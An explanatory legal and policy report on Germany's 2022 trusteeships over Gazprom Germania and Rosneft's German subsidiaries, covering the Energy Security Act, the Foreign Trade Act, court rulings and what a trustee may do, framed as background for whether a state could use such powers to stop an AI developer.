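# Germany's 2022 trusteeships over Gazprom Germania and Rosneft Deutschland, and what they imply for stopping an AI developer

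## The companies, the 2022 energy crisis and the 1975 law

In 2022 the German government took control of the German subsidiaries of two Russian energy groups, the gas exporter Gazprom and the oil company Rosneft. The Federal Ministry for Economic Affairs (hereafter the ministry) transferred the owners' voting rights to a federal regulator. Under this arrangement, which German law calls *Treuhandverwaltung*, or trusteeship, the state votes the shares but the owner keeps them. Germany nationalised the Gazprom subsidiary later that year, and it now trades as SEFE (Securing Energy for Europe). Rosneft still owns its German companies but has not controlled them since September 2022.

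The cases matter for governing AI developers, the companies that train and run advanced AI models, because they show a state taking over the direction of a private company within a day. German lawmakers wrote the trusteeship power to keep energy companies running. Whether a government could instead use such a power to make an AI developer stop depends a good deal on what Gazprom Germania and Rosneft Deutschland were, how German company law distributes control inside them, and what the statute was for.

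### A gas trader and shares in three refineries

Gazprom Germania GmbH was the holding company for Gazprom's business in Germany and several other European countries. According to the German economy ministry, then abbreviated BMWK (2022), that business covered energy trading, gas transport and gas storage. Its subsidiaries Wingas and WIEH sold gas, astora ran storage sites, and another subsidiary traded from London. An April analysis by Energy Central (2022) explained that European suppliers bought from Gazprom Germania and its subsidiaries rather than signing contracts with Gazprom's export company in Russia.

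Wingas said it covered about 20% of German gas sales. In November 2022, the European Commission put the whole group's share at 14% of the German gas supply market and 28% of the storage serving Germany, and said it also had pipelines in Germany and other member states (Energy Live News, *EU approves €225.6m German state aid to acquire Gazprom's German arm*, 2022). Gazprom had disrupted deliveries by then, which may explain some of the gap between the two market shares. By either estimate, the group was large enough for its failure to spread through the gas market.

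A default would have spread more through gas trading than through pipelines. Russian gas made up around 40% of German consumption in early 2022, and traders sold each unit of gas 2.8 times on average before anyone burned it. If a big seller defaults, every buyer below it in the chain still owes gas to its own customers and has to find a replacement at the current market price, which in the spring of 2022 was far above the price in most older contracts. Some intermediaries could have failed in turn, and because traders pool gas from many sources, Energy Central thought almost every end customer could feel the loss of one supplier.

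Rosneft's German business consisted of two companies, Rosneft Deutschland GmbH and RN Refining & Marketing GmbH, which the ministry has always placed under trusteeship together. They bought crude oil, had it processed and sold the products; the second company provided services to the first. Their main assets were minority and majority stakes in refineries, which OSW's *Derogation of Rosneft's German assets from US sanctions* (OSW is the Centre for Eastern Studies, a research institute in Warsaw) sets out as follows:

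| Refinery | Location | Stake of Rosneft's German companies |
|---|---|---|
| PCK | Schwedt, Brandenburg | 54.17% (37.5% through Rosneft Deutschland, 16.67% through RN Refining & Marketing) |
| MiRO | Karlsruhe | 24% |
| Bayernoil | Vohburg and Neustadt, Bavaria | 28.57% |

Together these stakes came to about 12% of German refining capacity, the third-largest share after Shell's and BP's. The companies also held shares in several oil pipelines, including 11% of the TAL line, which feeds refineries in southern Germany.

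The sensitive refinery was Schwedt, which provides the basic supply of oil products in north-eastern Germany and delivers to Berlin's airport. Its equipment suited Russian crude, which arrived through the Druzhba pipeline. The Bundesverwaltungsgericht, Germany's highest administrative court, described the refinery this way in *Anordnung der Treuhandverwaltung über inländische Tochterunternehmen des Rosneft-Konzerns*, when it ruled on Rosneft's lawsuit in March 2023. Changing suppliers meant finding new sources of oil and upgrading the pipeline from the port of Rostock, so Rosneft, as an owner, had a say in whether the region could do without Russian oil.

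### Who owned them

Until March 2022, the Russian parent company, Gazprom, owned all of Gazprom Export, which owned all of Gazprom Germania. Within a week, the ownership became obscure. The law firm Raue's *GAZPROM Germania under state control and now?* (2022) reconstructs the steps. On 25 March, Gazprom Export transferred its shares in Gazprom Germania to a St Petersburg company called Gazprom export business services. On 31 March, a second Russian company, Palmary, received 0.1% of that company. The St Petersburg company held the remaining 99.9% itself, and shares that a company holds in itself carry no votes, so Palmary had all the voting power. The ministry did not know who was behind Palmary.

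Rosneft's structure had more layers, but its ownership was clear. Rosneft Oil Company in Moscow had a subsidiary, also in Moscow, which owned RN Refining & Marketing directly and Rosneft Deutschland through a company in Luxembourg. Both German companies had their seat in Berlin. Every holding from the Moscow subsidiary down was 100%, so one group could decide everything the two companies did.

### What the votes are worth in a GmbH

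All three German companies are GmbHs (*Gesellschaften mit beschränkter Haftung*), or private limited companies, the usual form for a German subsidiary. Managing directors run the business and sign its contracts, but the shareholders vote to appoint and dismiss them and can give them binding instructions on how to run the company. A sole shareholder can do all this alone. In a German stock corporation, by contrast, the management board runs the company on its own responsibility, and shareholders generally cannot give it binding instructions.

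According to Raue's note on the Gazprom order, someone with all the votes in Gazprom Germania could in practice replace the management of the company and its subsidiaries, rewrite the articles of association, decide on large loans and long-term supply contracts, and buy or sell holdings in other companies. Someone who doesn't own the shares can do all of this if the law lets them cast the votes attached to those shares.

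Both sides used these rights within days of each other. On 1 April 2022 the St Petersburg company, acting as shareholder, resolved to liquidate Gazprom Germania and instructed its managers to do so. The voting rights passed to the trustee on 4 April. On 8 April the trustee had the company appoint an administrator with full power of attorney alongside the existing management, as Bundesnetzagentur (2022) announced. The administrator was Egbert Laege, a former board member of the European Energy Exchange. On 3 June, according to Bundesnetzagentur (2022), Laege became chief executive, replacing Igor Fedorov, who left by mutual agreement.

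### The order and the trustee

The ministry transferred the voting rights by administrative order (*Verwaltungsakt*). German authorities ordinarily use such orders to make binding decisions in individual cases, such as building permits and tax assessments. They do not need a court's permission first, but they normally have to hear the people affected and give reasons, and those people can challenge the order in court afterwards. For general rules, such as speed limits, the government uses a decree (*Rechtsverordnung*), under powers that parliament has given it.

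The votes passed to the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), which regulates electricity, gas, telecommunications, post and railways. Bundesnetzagentur's *Fiduciary for Securing Energy for Europe (SEFE)* describes it as an independent authority. The agency already had a role in gas shortages. If the market can no longer supply everyone, it becomes the "federal load distributor" and decides which users may draw how much gas. But it had not run a trading company before. The ministry decides whether there is to be a trusteeship and for how long, and the agency acts as shareholder.

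### A rationing law from the oil crisis

The Energy Security Act (*Energiesicherungsgesetz*), the statute behind most of this, goes back to the autumn of 1973, when the main oil-producing countries cut supplies and prices rose. In the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Sicherung der Energieversorgung* (1974), the bill for the permanent Act, the government reported that oil had grown from 21% of West Germany's primary energy use in 1960 to 55.3% in 1973, and that the country imported about 96% of its oil. Parliament passed a first, temporary act on 9 November 1973, and ten days later the government used it to order driving bans and speed limits.

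That act was due to expire at the end of 1974. The oil shortage had eased by then, but the government expected more shortages and wanted a lasting legal basis for dealing with them. The permanent Act dates from 20 December 1974, but its short title included the year 1975 for decades because it was to apply from 1 January 1975.

The 1975 law mainly gave the government the power to ration energy by decree. If a disruption of oil or gas imports endangered the energy supply, and market measures could not fix the problem in time or at reasonable cost, the government could regulate the production, transport, storage, distribution and use of all forms of energy. It could also set maximum prices and restrict driving by place, time, route, speed or group of users. Companies had to keep records and report quantities and prices.

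The bill limited these powers. A decree could go no further than strictly necessary. One issued during a crisis without the consent of the Bundesrat, the chamber of the federal states, could last six months at most. The government had to repeal or suspend its decrees once the danger had passed, or if both chambers of parliament demanded it. The bill provided compensation for expropriation, which in this setting meant things like requisitioned fuel. It did not allow the government to take over the management of an energy company.

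Hardly anyone had reason to notice the omission, because the Act's crisis powers went unused. They take effect only once the government formally declares a crisis, and lawmakers revising the Act in 2022 noted that this had never happened. The driving bans of 1973 were based on the Act's temporary predecessor.

Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and on 30 March Germany declared the first of the three warning levels in its gas emergency plan. Under the Act, the load distributor could allocate gas and adjust contracts. But as Energy Central pointed out, the rules did not settle who would pay the difference between old contract prices and the much higher market price if a Gazprom subsidiary failed. Germany therefore had to worry about the collapse of a gas supplier as well as a gas shortage, and rationing addressed only the shortage.

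### The amendments of 2022

The three governing parties, the Social Democrats, the Greens and the Free Democrats, introduced a bill on 26 April 2022, three weeks after the ministry had taken control of Gazprom Germania under another statute, the Foreign Trade Act. The Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Energiesicherungsgesetzes 1975 und anderer energiewirtschaftlicher Vorschriften* (2022) gives two main reasons for the bill. The first was that the Russian attack had drastically worsened an already tense energy market, so the state had to be able to act fast. The second, which reads like a description of the Palmary affair, was that unclear ownership and influence at operators of critical infrastructure (installations whose failure would cause serious shortages or endanger public safety) could keep those operators from doing their job.

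Part of the bill updated the old rationing law. These provisions made explicit that decrees could order energy saving and stockpiling, set up a digital platform for allocating gas, and provided for gas deliveries to neighbouring EU states in an emergency. The bill also amended a separate energy statute to require gas storage operators to give twelve months' notice and get the Federal Network Agency's approval before closing a site.

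The larger change was a new chapter of "special measures". Section 17 introduced trusteeships over energy companies that operate critical infrastructure, and sections 18 to 23 allowed expropriation as a last resort. Another section let energy suppliers raise prices if gas imports fell sharply. The chapter is separate from the crisis powers and section 17 has its own conditions, so the ministry can order a trusteeship without the government first declaring a national energy crisis. The drafters still regarded a trusteeship as an exception, and their cost estimate assumed six officials working for six months, at about €338,400.

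The Bundestag adopted the bill on 12 May (Bundesrat, *Gesetz zur Änderung des Energiesicherungsgesetzes 1975 und anderer energiewirtschaftlicher Vorschriften*, 2022). More changes followed on 7 July, as part of a law on reserve power plants (Bundesrat, *Gesetz zur Bereithaltung von Ersatzkraftwerken zur Reduzierung des Gasverbrauchs im Stromsektor*, 2022). These changes, which took effect on 12 July, added rules to make it easier for the state to stabilise energy companies in financial trouble, and powers to issue decrees to prevent a crisis. By November the Act also contained section 17a on capital measures (state-ordered changes to a company's share capital), which BMWK (2022) named as the legal basis for nationalising SEFE.

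### Timeline, March 2022 to 2026

The two cases ran separately from the autumn of 2022. SEFE's nationalisation and refinancing were complete by the end of December, and Gazprom let the deadline for a court challenge pass, according to OSW's *EC conditionally approves state aid to Uniper and SEFE* (2023). Rosneft sued and lost. Its trusteeship was renewed for up to six months at a time until February 2026, when the ministry moved it to section 6a of the Foreign Trade Act and removed the end date. Bundesnetzagentur's *Fiduciary management* lists this as the most recent extension. Russia meanwhile took similar steps against Western energy companies, which Global Trade Alert's *Germany* (2022), an entry in a database of trade measures, mentions alongside the German ones.

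| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 23 March 2022 | Rosneft Deutschland's managers ask the ministry for help because their bank and other partners are pulling back | Bundesverwaltungsgericht |
| 25 March to 1 April 2022 | Gazprom Export transfers Gazprom Germania; the new shareholder orders its liquidation | Raue |
| 4 April 2022 | The ministry places Gazprom Germania under trusteeship, using section 6 of the Foreign Trade Act | Bundesnetzagentur |
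| 12 May 2022 | The Bundestag passes the first amendment of the Energy Security Act | Bundesrat |
| 17 June 2022 | A new order puts the Gazprom Germania trusteeship on the Energy Security Act; the company becomes SEFE on 20 June | Bundesnetzagentur |
| 7 July 2022 | The Bundestag passes the second amendment | Bundesrat |
| 16 September 2022 | The ministry publishes its order of 14 September over Rosneft's German companies | Bundesverwaltungsgericht |
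| 14 November 2022 | The ministry announces the nationalisation of SEFE | BMWK |
| 15 December 2022 | The trusteeship over SEFE ends | Bundesnetzagentur |
| 14 March 2023 | The Federal Administrative Court dismisses Rosneft's lawsuit | Bundesverwaltungsgericht |
| 25 April 2023 | Russia places Unipro and a Fortum company under temporary state management | Global Trade Alert |
| 29 October 2025 | The United States exempts Rosneft's German companies from new sanctions until 29 April 2026 | OSW |
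| 27 February 2026 | The ministry extends the Rosneft trusteeship for an unlimited period, so no renewal falls due later in 2026 | Bundesnetzagentur |

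## The emergency order over Gazprom Germania in April 2022

Germany placed Gazprom Germania under trusteeship on 4 April 2022 using section 6 of the Foreign Trade Act, a general clause on dangers that arise from cross-border business. The Energy Security Act contained no trusteeship power at the time, and the Bundestag did not pass one until 12 May. The ministry moved the trusteeship to the new section 17 of the Energy Security Act on 17 June, three months before it used the same section for Rosneft's German companies.

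To use section 6, which is not specific to energy, the ministry had to treat the case as an unlawful foreign acquisition. The events of the previous ten days happened to allow that.

### From 25 March to 4 April

Even before the shares changed hands, customers and trading partners had begun to avoid Gazprom's European subsidiaries after the invasion of Ukraine. Bloomberg's *Russia's Gazprom Exits German Unit; New Owner Isn't Disclosed* (2022) reported that the German government was weighing options for the gas trader Wingas in the last week of March. On 29 March the European Commission searched several gas companies' offices in Germany on suspicion of anti-competitive conduct. S&P Global's *Gazprom says has 'terminated' participation in German subsidiary Gazprom Germania* (2022) said that media reports had named Gazprom Germania and Wingas among the companies searched, but that the Commission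 would not confirm this.

The shares were transferred to Gazprom export business services on 25 March, and Palmary acquired the votes on 31 March. Nobody reported either change to the ministry. On Friday, 1 April, Gazprom announced that it had ended its participation in Gazprom Germania the day before but did not name a new owner. The liquidation resolution dates from the same day.

Little is known about Palmary. According to the Russian business register, it was set up in October 2021, had a Moscow address and appointed a new general director on 30 March, the day before it acquired the votes (Bloomberg, *Germany seizes control of Gazprom unit to secure gas supply*). A note by the law firm Linklaters, *The curious case of Gazprom Germania* (2022), added that public sources seemed to identify Palmary's chief executive as a DJ with no experience in energy. The group he apparently now controlled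 had revenue of €12.7 billion in 2020.

The ministry learned of the transfers from public records. According to Cleary Trade Watch (2022), a law firm's blog, it noticed the first in a new list of shareholders at the German commercial register and the second in an extract from the Russian register. That extract was dated Friday 1 April, so the ministry is unlikely to have had records of both transfers before then. It published the order the following Monday, still without knowing who owned Palmary.

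Officials had only one weekend to prepare the order, but the ministry had been considering a trusteeship over Rosneft's German companies since late March, according to the Rosneft judgment reproduced by the legal database Omnilex (2023). BusinessLIVE's *Germany takes over Gazprom Germania to ensure energy supply* (2022) reported that on 4 April Robert Habeck, then economy minister, named Rosneft's bid for control of the Schwedt refinery as the next issue. The unreported transfer therefore seems to have given the ministry a legal basis for a type of intervention it was already considering. It is unclear whether the ministry would have acted that early without the liquidation resolution.

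### What section 6 allows

Foreign trade is free in principle under German law, and the Foreign Trade Act sets out how the state may restrict it. The government normally does so by decree, but section 6 also allows "individual intervention" by administrative order. Under the English version of the section in the compliance database Respectus (*Aussenwirtschaftsgesetz (AWG) v. 6. Juni 2013*), the authorities may restrict "legal transactions and actions" or impose "obligations to act" "to avert a danger pertaining in an individual case" to certain public interests.

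The Act attaches these conditions:

- The matter has to belong to foreign trade and payments. The section gives the ministry no hold over purely domestic business.
- The danger has to threaten an interest listed in section 4, such as essential security interests, foreign relations, or public order or security. The ministry relied on public order and security.
- The restriction may go no further than necessary and must interfere as little as possible with economic freedom. The ministry has to lift it once the reasons for it no longer apply.
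- The order lapses after six months unless the government replaces it with a decree.
- The Foreign Office and the finance ministry have to agree. In urgent cases the economy ministry need only consult them and the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank.

The ministry appears to have taken the urgent route, since Raue reports that it issued the order "in consultation with" all three.

Parliament added this section in 1992 because decrees could take too long, and did not design it for company takeovers. Hogan Lovells' *German Federal Network Agency takes over Gazprom Germania as trustee* (2022) explains that lawmakers amended it in late 2019 so that Germany could freeze the assets of people on United Nations sanctions lists before the EU had acted. The Financial Action Task Force, an international body that sets standards against terrorist financing, had demanded immediate implementation. Germany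 used the section again in the Covid-19 pandemic to temporarily restrict exports of protective medical equipment. In both cases the state restricted what people could do with money or goods, sometimes within hours, but did not take anyone's place as a shareholder.

### The four clauses of the order

The order appeared in the Federal Gazette on 4 April and took effect at once. It had four operative clauses:

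1. The Federal Network Agency becomes trustee of all voting rights in Gazprom Germania until 30 September 2022.
2. The shareholders may not exercise their votes.
3. The votes pass to the agency, which may in particular dismiss and appoint managing directors and give them instructions.
4. The power to manage and dispose of the company's assets is restricted, and its use requires the agency's approval.

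The end date in clause 1 was four days short of the six-month limit. Other governments seem to have set their own dates by it. On 2 May the US Treasury's sanctions office (OFAC, 2022) permitted dealings with Gazprom Germania that its rules on Russian debt and equity would otherwise have prohibited, and this permission also ran until 30 September.

Clause 2 applied to whoever the shareholder turned out to be, so it reached further than the Foreign Trade Act, which already barred an acquirer from voting before the ministry had cleared the purchase. The statutory ban covers only votes that come with the acquisition. In the ministry's view, the acquisition had no legal effect for the time being, so Gazprom Export was still the shareholder and the statutory ban did not stop it from voting.

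Clause 3 made the measure a trusteeship. With clause 2 alone, the liquidation would have stalled, but no one could have replaced a managing director or passed any other shareholders' resolution. Clause 4 required prior approval, which let the trustee block a transaction before it happened. Votes are a slower way to stop a payment or a sale, because under German company law a contract that managers sign against their shareholder's instructions can still bind the company. A government that wanted to stop a company from doing something, rather than keep it going, would probably learn more from clause 4 than from clause 3.

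### The ministry's argument

The ministry's reasoning started from the rules on foreign investment. A buyer from outside the EU and the European Free Trade Association who acquires 10% or more of the votes in a German operator of critical infrastructure, directly or indirectly, has to notify the ministry and wait for clearance. Until then the purchase is provisionally invalid and the buyer may not vote. Palmary had indirectly acquired 100% of the votes without notifying the ministry, and the new shareholder had still voted to liquidate the company.

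The ministry inferred from this that the acquirer did not intend to obey the rules and would probably break them again. The Act gives the ministry two months to open an investment review after it learns of the purchase agreement, and four more to decide once it has all the documents, so a liquidation could be well advanced before the review ended. The danger to public order and security, on this argument, was that an unknown foreign buyer would make hard-to-reverse changes before the state had finished examining the purchase. BMWK (2022) said that the trusteeship would prevent a "fait accompli contrary to the law".

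According to Linklaters, the ministry also called the trusteeship the mildest measure available. That is debatable if the aim was only to protect the review. An order forbidding the liquidation and any large sale of assets would have interfered less with ownership, and buyers who ignored the voting ban already faced up to five years in prison. The ministry could answer that an owner in Russia with unknown backers had little to fear from German prosecutors, and that this owner had already ignored one prohibition.

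A stronger reason for going further was that Gazprom Germania had no owner who would look after it. Gazprom said it had left the company, and Germany did not recognise Palmary as the new owner. A company trading gas on this scale needs someone who can appoint managers and approve large loans. BMWK also gave this reason, saying a trustee was needed to keep the business running and secure supply. This is a good reason for a trusteeship, but it concerns the gas supply, whereas the legal argument had been about an investment review.

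Some customers' contracts with Gazprom Germania's subsidiaries may have let them withdraw if control of the company changed. Raue argued that customers could not rely on such clauses, because the sale was provisionally invalid and so control had not changed under German law. The contracts under which Wingas imported gas from Gazprom Export were less secure, because the transfer was presumably valid in Russia.

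### Lawyers' doubts

Constitutional lawyers began to disagree within days. *Energiesicherheit durch Außenwirtschaftsrecht*, a comment published on Verfassungsblog on 6 April 2022, argued that investment control could, at least in the short term, keep companies central to the energy supply from passing to unknown buyers and being dissolved, but that Germany would need another answer for the longer term.

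A day later, Tietje (2022), in *Eine "treue Hand" für schwere Zeiten*, called the measure politically and economically convincing but legally questionable, mainly because of its form. The ministry had appointed the trustee by administrative order under section 6 of the Foreign Trade Act, citing section 15 in support. Section 15 says the government may provide by decree for transferring voting rights to a trustee to protect an investment review, but no such decree existed, as the ministry acknowledged in its reasons for the order.

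Tietje rejected the argument that the power to issue a general decree includes the lesser power to issue an order in a single case, because the two instruments follow different rules. The constitution sets special requirements for any statute that lets the government legislate by decree, and decrees have their own procedure. An administrative order, by contrast, can take effect even if it is unlawful, and the authority can enforce it immediately. The affected company and its shareholder would therefore lose protection if the ministry could swap one for the other.

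Tietje also found the reasoning circular. Section 6 is an exception to the freedom of foreign trade, and lawyers read exceptions narrowly. On that reading, it cannot add a second layer to prohibitions found elsewhere in the Act. The ministry had declared a breach of section 15 to be a danger under section 6, and so used a remedy that section 15 reserves for decrees. Tietje warned of lawsuits in German courts and of an expropriation claim under the investment treaty between Germany and Russia.

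The objection is strongest against clause 3. Excluding the shareholder's votes and requiring approval for disposals are restrictions of "actions" in the ordinary sense of section 6. Transferring the votes to an agency is harder to describe as a restriction or an obligation to act. If the general power covered such a transfer, parliament would have had little reason to write a separate rule on trustees into section 15. The ministry's best defence is that parliament created section 6 for cases in which a decree would come too late, and the liquidation resolution was only three days old. That justifies acting quickly, but it is a weaker reason to read the general words as including a trusteeship. The governing parties introduced a bill for an express power on 26 April, which suggests that they did not want to rely on section 6 for long.

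### The trustee's first steps

On 5 April, Gazprom recalled its representatives from the management bodies of Gazprom Germania and the companies under its control, and demanded that all these companies stop using the Gazprom name (Interfax's *Gazprom recalling own managers, brand from Gazprom Germania assets* (2022)). Igor Fedorov nevertheless remained chief executive of Gazprom Germania until June.

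Bundesnetzagentur did not dismiss the management straight away, although clause 3 allowed it to. On 8 April it chose Egbert Laege as administrator, noting that he had been on the board of the gas company E.ON Ruhrgas and had worked at E.ON Global Commodities. This gave the agency someone who could sign for the company at once, while managers who knew its contracts stayed in place.

The agency also took control of payments. In a letter to banks, business partners, service providers and customers, seen by Reuters, it promised that Gazprom Germania would make only payments that maintained the business, to prevent an "uncontrolled outflow of funds". The approval requirement in clause 4 allowed the agency to enforce this limit. The agency also promised that the company would pay what it owed, and asked the recipients not to cut ties. It warned that if the company became insolvent, trading firms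 could collapse, gas transport would suffer and storage caverns would stay empty.

This reassurance mattered because a trusteeship brings in no money. Raue noted that neither the agency nor the federal government became liable for the company's contracts. The credit agency Creditreform had suspended Gazprom Germania's rating on 1 April, and many supply contracts let a partner demand collateral if the seller's credit worsens, then terminate if it does not arrive. Nervous partners could therefore have used up the company's cash by demanding collateral, even with the state voting its shares.

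The London trading arm said in an email, reported by BNN Bloomberg (2022) on 13 April, that some trading partners had resumed business while others were still "digesting recent events". Banks remained slow, which the company attributed to cautious sanctions checks. State control evidently helped, but some partners still had doubts after nine days.

Officials said the measure was temporary. The government said on 4 April that it would not end up owning the company, and later that month the agency said that "no expropriation and no nationalisation has taken place" (Reuters' *Gazprom Germania has not been nationalised*). This was correct at the time, but the ministry ordered the company nationalised seven months later.

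### The change of legal basis in June

By June the original justification no longer fitted the problem. Section 6 allowed the trusteeship only until early October, and the ministry had tied it to an investment review that had to end eventually. The company was also running out of money, after Russian sanctions had cut it off from cheap gas under old contracts. Bundesministerium der Finanzen's *Vorläufige Haushaltsführung 2022* (2022), a letter of 16 June about an emergency loan, warned that insolvency was imminent and would probably cause numerous municipal utilities to fail.

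On 14 June the government announced that it would extend its control of the company and change the legal basis (Kędzierski 2022, *Niemcy*). The ministry issued the new order on 17 June. It ended the trusteeship under the Foreign Trade Act and reappointed the Federal Network Agency under section 17 until 15 December (Bundesnetzagentur, *Fiduciary management of SEFE Securing Energy for Europe GmbH*). Three days later the company took the name SEFE and said that subsidiaries with "Gazprom" in their names would also be renamed (SEFE 2022).

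The same trustee kept the voting rights under different conditions. The section 17 column below follows the statute text in TH Wildau's *Gesetz zur Sicherung der Energieversorgung*.

| | Section 6, Foreign Trade Act | Section 17, Energy Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Required danger | A danger to public order or security, or another listed interest, in foreign trade | A concrete danger that the company will fail in its tasks for the energy supply, with a threat to security of supply |
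| Trusteeship | Not mentioned | Expressly provided for, by administrative order |
| Time limit | Six months, unless a decree replaces the order | Six months, renewable by up to six months at a time |
| End date for Gazprom Germania | 30 September 2022 | 15 December 2022 |

After 17 June, Palmary hardly mattered for the trusteeship. The ministry now had to show that the company would probably fail to do its job without a trustee, rather than that a foreign buyer had broken a reporting rule or might frustrate a review. The new test was much closer to what had worried officials since March. The ministry could also renew the trusteeship for as long as that danger lasted.

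The new legal basis removed Tietje's objection to the form, because parliament had now expressly allowed the ministry to appoint a trustee by administrative order. The constitutional debate continued, however. In May, before the ministry had used section 17, the lawyers Faber and Schröder (2022) wrote in *Neue Instrumente für die Versorgungssicherheit* that the Act's provisions on trusteeship and expropriation were testing the limits of the German constitution.

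## What a trusteeship takes from the owner and what it leaves

Section 17 of the Energy Security Act sets the terms on which a federal body may take over an owner's votes and protects some of what the owner keeps. The wording below comes from the June 2023 version of the statute, as published by TH Wildau. Germany's economy ministry (Bundesministerium für Wirtschaft und Klimaschutz) applied the section to Rosneft's German companies on 14 September 2022, in its *Anordnung gemäß § 17 des Energiesicherungsgesetzes* (2022).

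### Which companies the ministry can target

The company must operate critical energy infrastructure, either itself or through an affiliated company. There must also be a concrete danger that it will fail in its tasks without a trusteeship, meaning that a reasonable official may infer from the facts that harm is sufficiently likely. The failure must also threaten security of supply.

A regulation sets size thresholds for each type of installation. A refinery counts as critical infrastructure if it produces at least 420,000 tonnes of fuel a year. The Schwedt refinery made about 3.7 million tonnes of diesel alone in 2021, well above the threshold. But Rosneft argued that its German companies did not operate the refinery, which belongs to a separate company, PCK Raffinerie GmbH.

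The Bundesverwaltungsgericht rejected this in March 2023. It held that anyone with a determining influence on an installation's condition or operation is an operator, and that an installation can have several. The judges relied on a 2019 agreement between the refinery's owners. Schwedt processed crude for its owners without aiming to make a profit itself, and each owner could use the capacity in proportion to its stake. A committee of owners gave the refinery's managers instructions. Many of the committee's decisions had to be unanimous, so every owner could veto them. An owner could also go ahead at its own expense with an expansion costing more than €50 million if the others refused to fund it.

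On this reading, a minority shareholder with a veto can be an operator without running anything day to day. The court chose a wide definition because the section is meant to avert danger, and anyone who can block decisions can also endanger supply. German pollution law, by contrast, recognises only one operator per installation.

The reference to affiliated companies further widens the range of companies covered to include all the parent companies in a group and their affiliates, according to *Operation of critical infrastructures and public security* (2022), a note by the law firm Oppenhoff. A law of March 2026 changed the definition of the companies covered, but lexmea's *Energiesicherungsgesetz* shows that the old version of section 17(1) continues to apply until a new regulation on critical infrastructure is in force.

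Companies wholly owned by German public bodies, such as many municipal utilities, are exempt, as are those owned by public bodies elsewhere in the EU or the European Economic Area. Russian state ownership gives no such protection. Otherwise, nationality does not affect who can be targeted, and the court said a German company in the same situation would have to accept the same intrusion.

### What passes to the trustee

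The statute lists three things that an order may "in particular" provide for, so the list is not exhaustive. The Rosneft order used all three and had six points:

1. The Federal Network Agency becomes trustee of all voting rights in both companies until 15 March 2023.
2. The shareholders may not exercise their votes.
3. The votes pass to the agency, which may dismiss and appoint managing directors and give them instructions.
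4. The managers' power to administer and dispose of the companies' assets is restricted and depends on the agency's consent.
5. Rosneft Deutschland bears the costs of its trusteeship and pays advances if the agency asks.
6. RN Refining & Marketing does the same for its own.

Points 1 to 4 follow the Gazprom Germania order from April, whose pattern parliament had since written into section 17. The court held that the ministry did not have to give detailed reasons for the design of the Rosneft order, because the design matched the examples in the statute.

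As with Gazprom Germania, the votes let the trustee direct the managers, and the consent requirement lets it stop a payment before it is made. The trustee needed both powers at Rosneft Deutschland. On 14 September the managers Rosneft had chosen were still in place, and one of them later testified that he had remained bound by instructions from the parent company. The ministry also had reports that the parent was trying to get money out of the German companies through advance payments.

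A trustee who held only the voting rights could have dismissed a manager who made such a payment, but perhaps only after the money had reached Moscow. The court upheld the consent requirement because managers appointed by the owners might otherwise have made decisions or disposed of assets contrary to the trusteeship's aims.

A consent requirement alone would not have been enough either. It would have let the agency block a transfer, but not order engineering work on the pipeline from Rostock. It also would not have changed who was in charge of the companies. Banks and insurers were refusing to deal with them even where sanctions allowed it, and the court regarded Rosneft's influence as a major cause.

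Point 4 goes slightly further than the example in Section 17 of the statute, which makes disposals subject to consent. The order also required consent for administering assets. The difference could matter because German law separates the contract to sell something from the transfer of ownership, and a "disposal" is only the transfer. Managers bound only by the statutory wording might still sign a sale that the company could not carry out, leaving it owing damages.

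Section 17 does not specify what happens if managers transfer an asset without consent. German insolvency courts can impose a similar restriction, and a transfer that violates it is void. A court would probably treat a transfer that violates Section 17 the same way, since a consent requirement that managers could ignore would protect very little.

### The duty to continue the business

Section 17(5) requires the trustee to use these powers to work towards continuing the company's operations in line with their importance for the energy supply. The court similarly understood a company's "tasks" as the contribution to supply it had been making through its ordinary business, whether or not it had a legal duty to deliver or a mandate from the state.

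A trustee can change a company's business while keeping it running. The court held that a company's tasks include preparing for foreseeable changes in the market so that it can keep supplying customers. On 15 December 2022 the agency instructed Rosneft's German companies to stop buying Russian crude from the new year. This ended the supply relationship that was presumably Rosneft's reason for wanting the refinery.

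Rosneft's holding companies argued that the instruction showed the trusteeship's real purpose was to ban imports without a legal basis. The judges considered the instruction only as evidence of what the ministry had intended in September. They found no plan for such a ban, partly because the agency had waited three months and given the instruction shortly before the deadline, when it was harder to carry out.

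The duty therefore protects the fuel supply more than any particular way of producing fuel. A trustee can drop a supplier or change a contract if that helps keep the refinery running. Section 17 offers no obvious basis for closing the refinery merely because the state thinks it should not exist.

The trustee may not transfer the shares in the company. It may transfer company assets to another legal entity as part of continuing the business, but only if this is necessary to preserve the company's value. The rule on assets presumably covers things like a pipeline stake or a storage site, but not everyday sales, since an oil company has to sell petrol. It stops the trustee from leaving the owner with shares in an empty company.

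### Who pays and who can claim compensation

The company pays for the trusteeship. The ministry justified this by saying it expected the business to benefit, since partners were likely to come back once the state was in charge. The court noted that the cost also fell indirectly on the owners, because each company had a single shareholder.

Section 17(7) provides for appropriate compensation only where a trusteeship goes beyond the "social obligation" of property. The German constitution says that property entails obligations and that its use should also serve the public good, and an owner has to accept restrictions within that obligation without payment. According to Oppenhoff, a trusteeship will go beyond it only in special cases, when the burden on the owner becomes unreasonable.

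The owner must apply to the ministry within one month of the trusteeship's end, and the ministry decides with the finance ministry's agreement. Only someone who can invoke the constitutional right to property may apply. That rules out Rosneft's subsidiary in Moscow, because companies based outside the EU do not have this right in Germany. The court was unsure about the Luxembourg holding company, since shareholders controlled by the Russian state held 50.76% of Rosneft and Qatar's investment company held another 18.46%. It left the question open because it considered the order justified either way.

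A private German owner might therefore have a claim where a Russian state company would have none. The exclusion appears to cover only claims under the Act. The court noted that lawmakers had not meant to override investment treaties, under which a foreign owner may still have rights.

### An example with numbers

Suppose a company called Hafentank runs fuel depots large enough to count as critical infrastructure. It is worth €100 million and makes €10 million a year. Alpha owns 60% of the shares and Beta owns 40%, and shareholders decide by simple majority. Alpha wants as much cash as possible, while Beta would rather repair the pumps. The ministry puts Hafentank under trusteeship, which costs the company €1 million a year.

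| Decision | Before the trusteeship | During the trusteeship |
|---|---|---|
| Dividend | Alpha outvotes Beta, and Hafentank pays out all €10 million: €6 million to Alpha, €4 million to Beta. | Profit after costs is €9 million. The trustee votes to pay out €3 million and spend €6 million on repairs. Alpha gets €1.8 million, Beta €1.2 million. |
| Sale of a depot worth €30 million | Alpha votes to sell, and the managers carry out the sale over Beta's objection. | Alpha cannot order a sale, and the managers need the trustee's consent. The trustee may sell only if this is necessary to preserve Hafentank's value, and the €30 million goes to Hafentank. |
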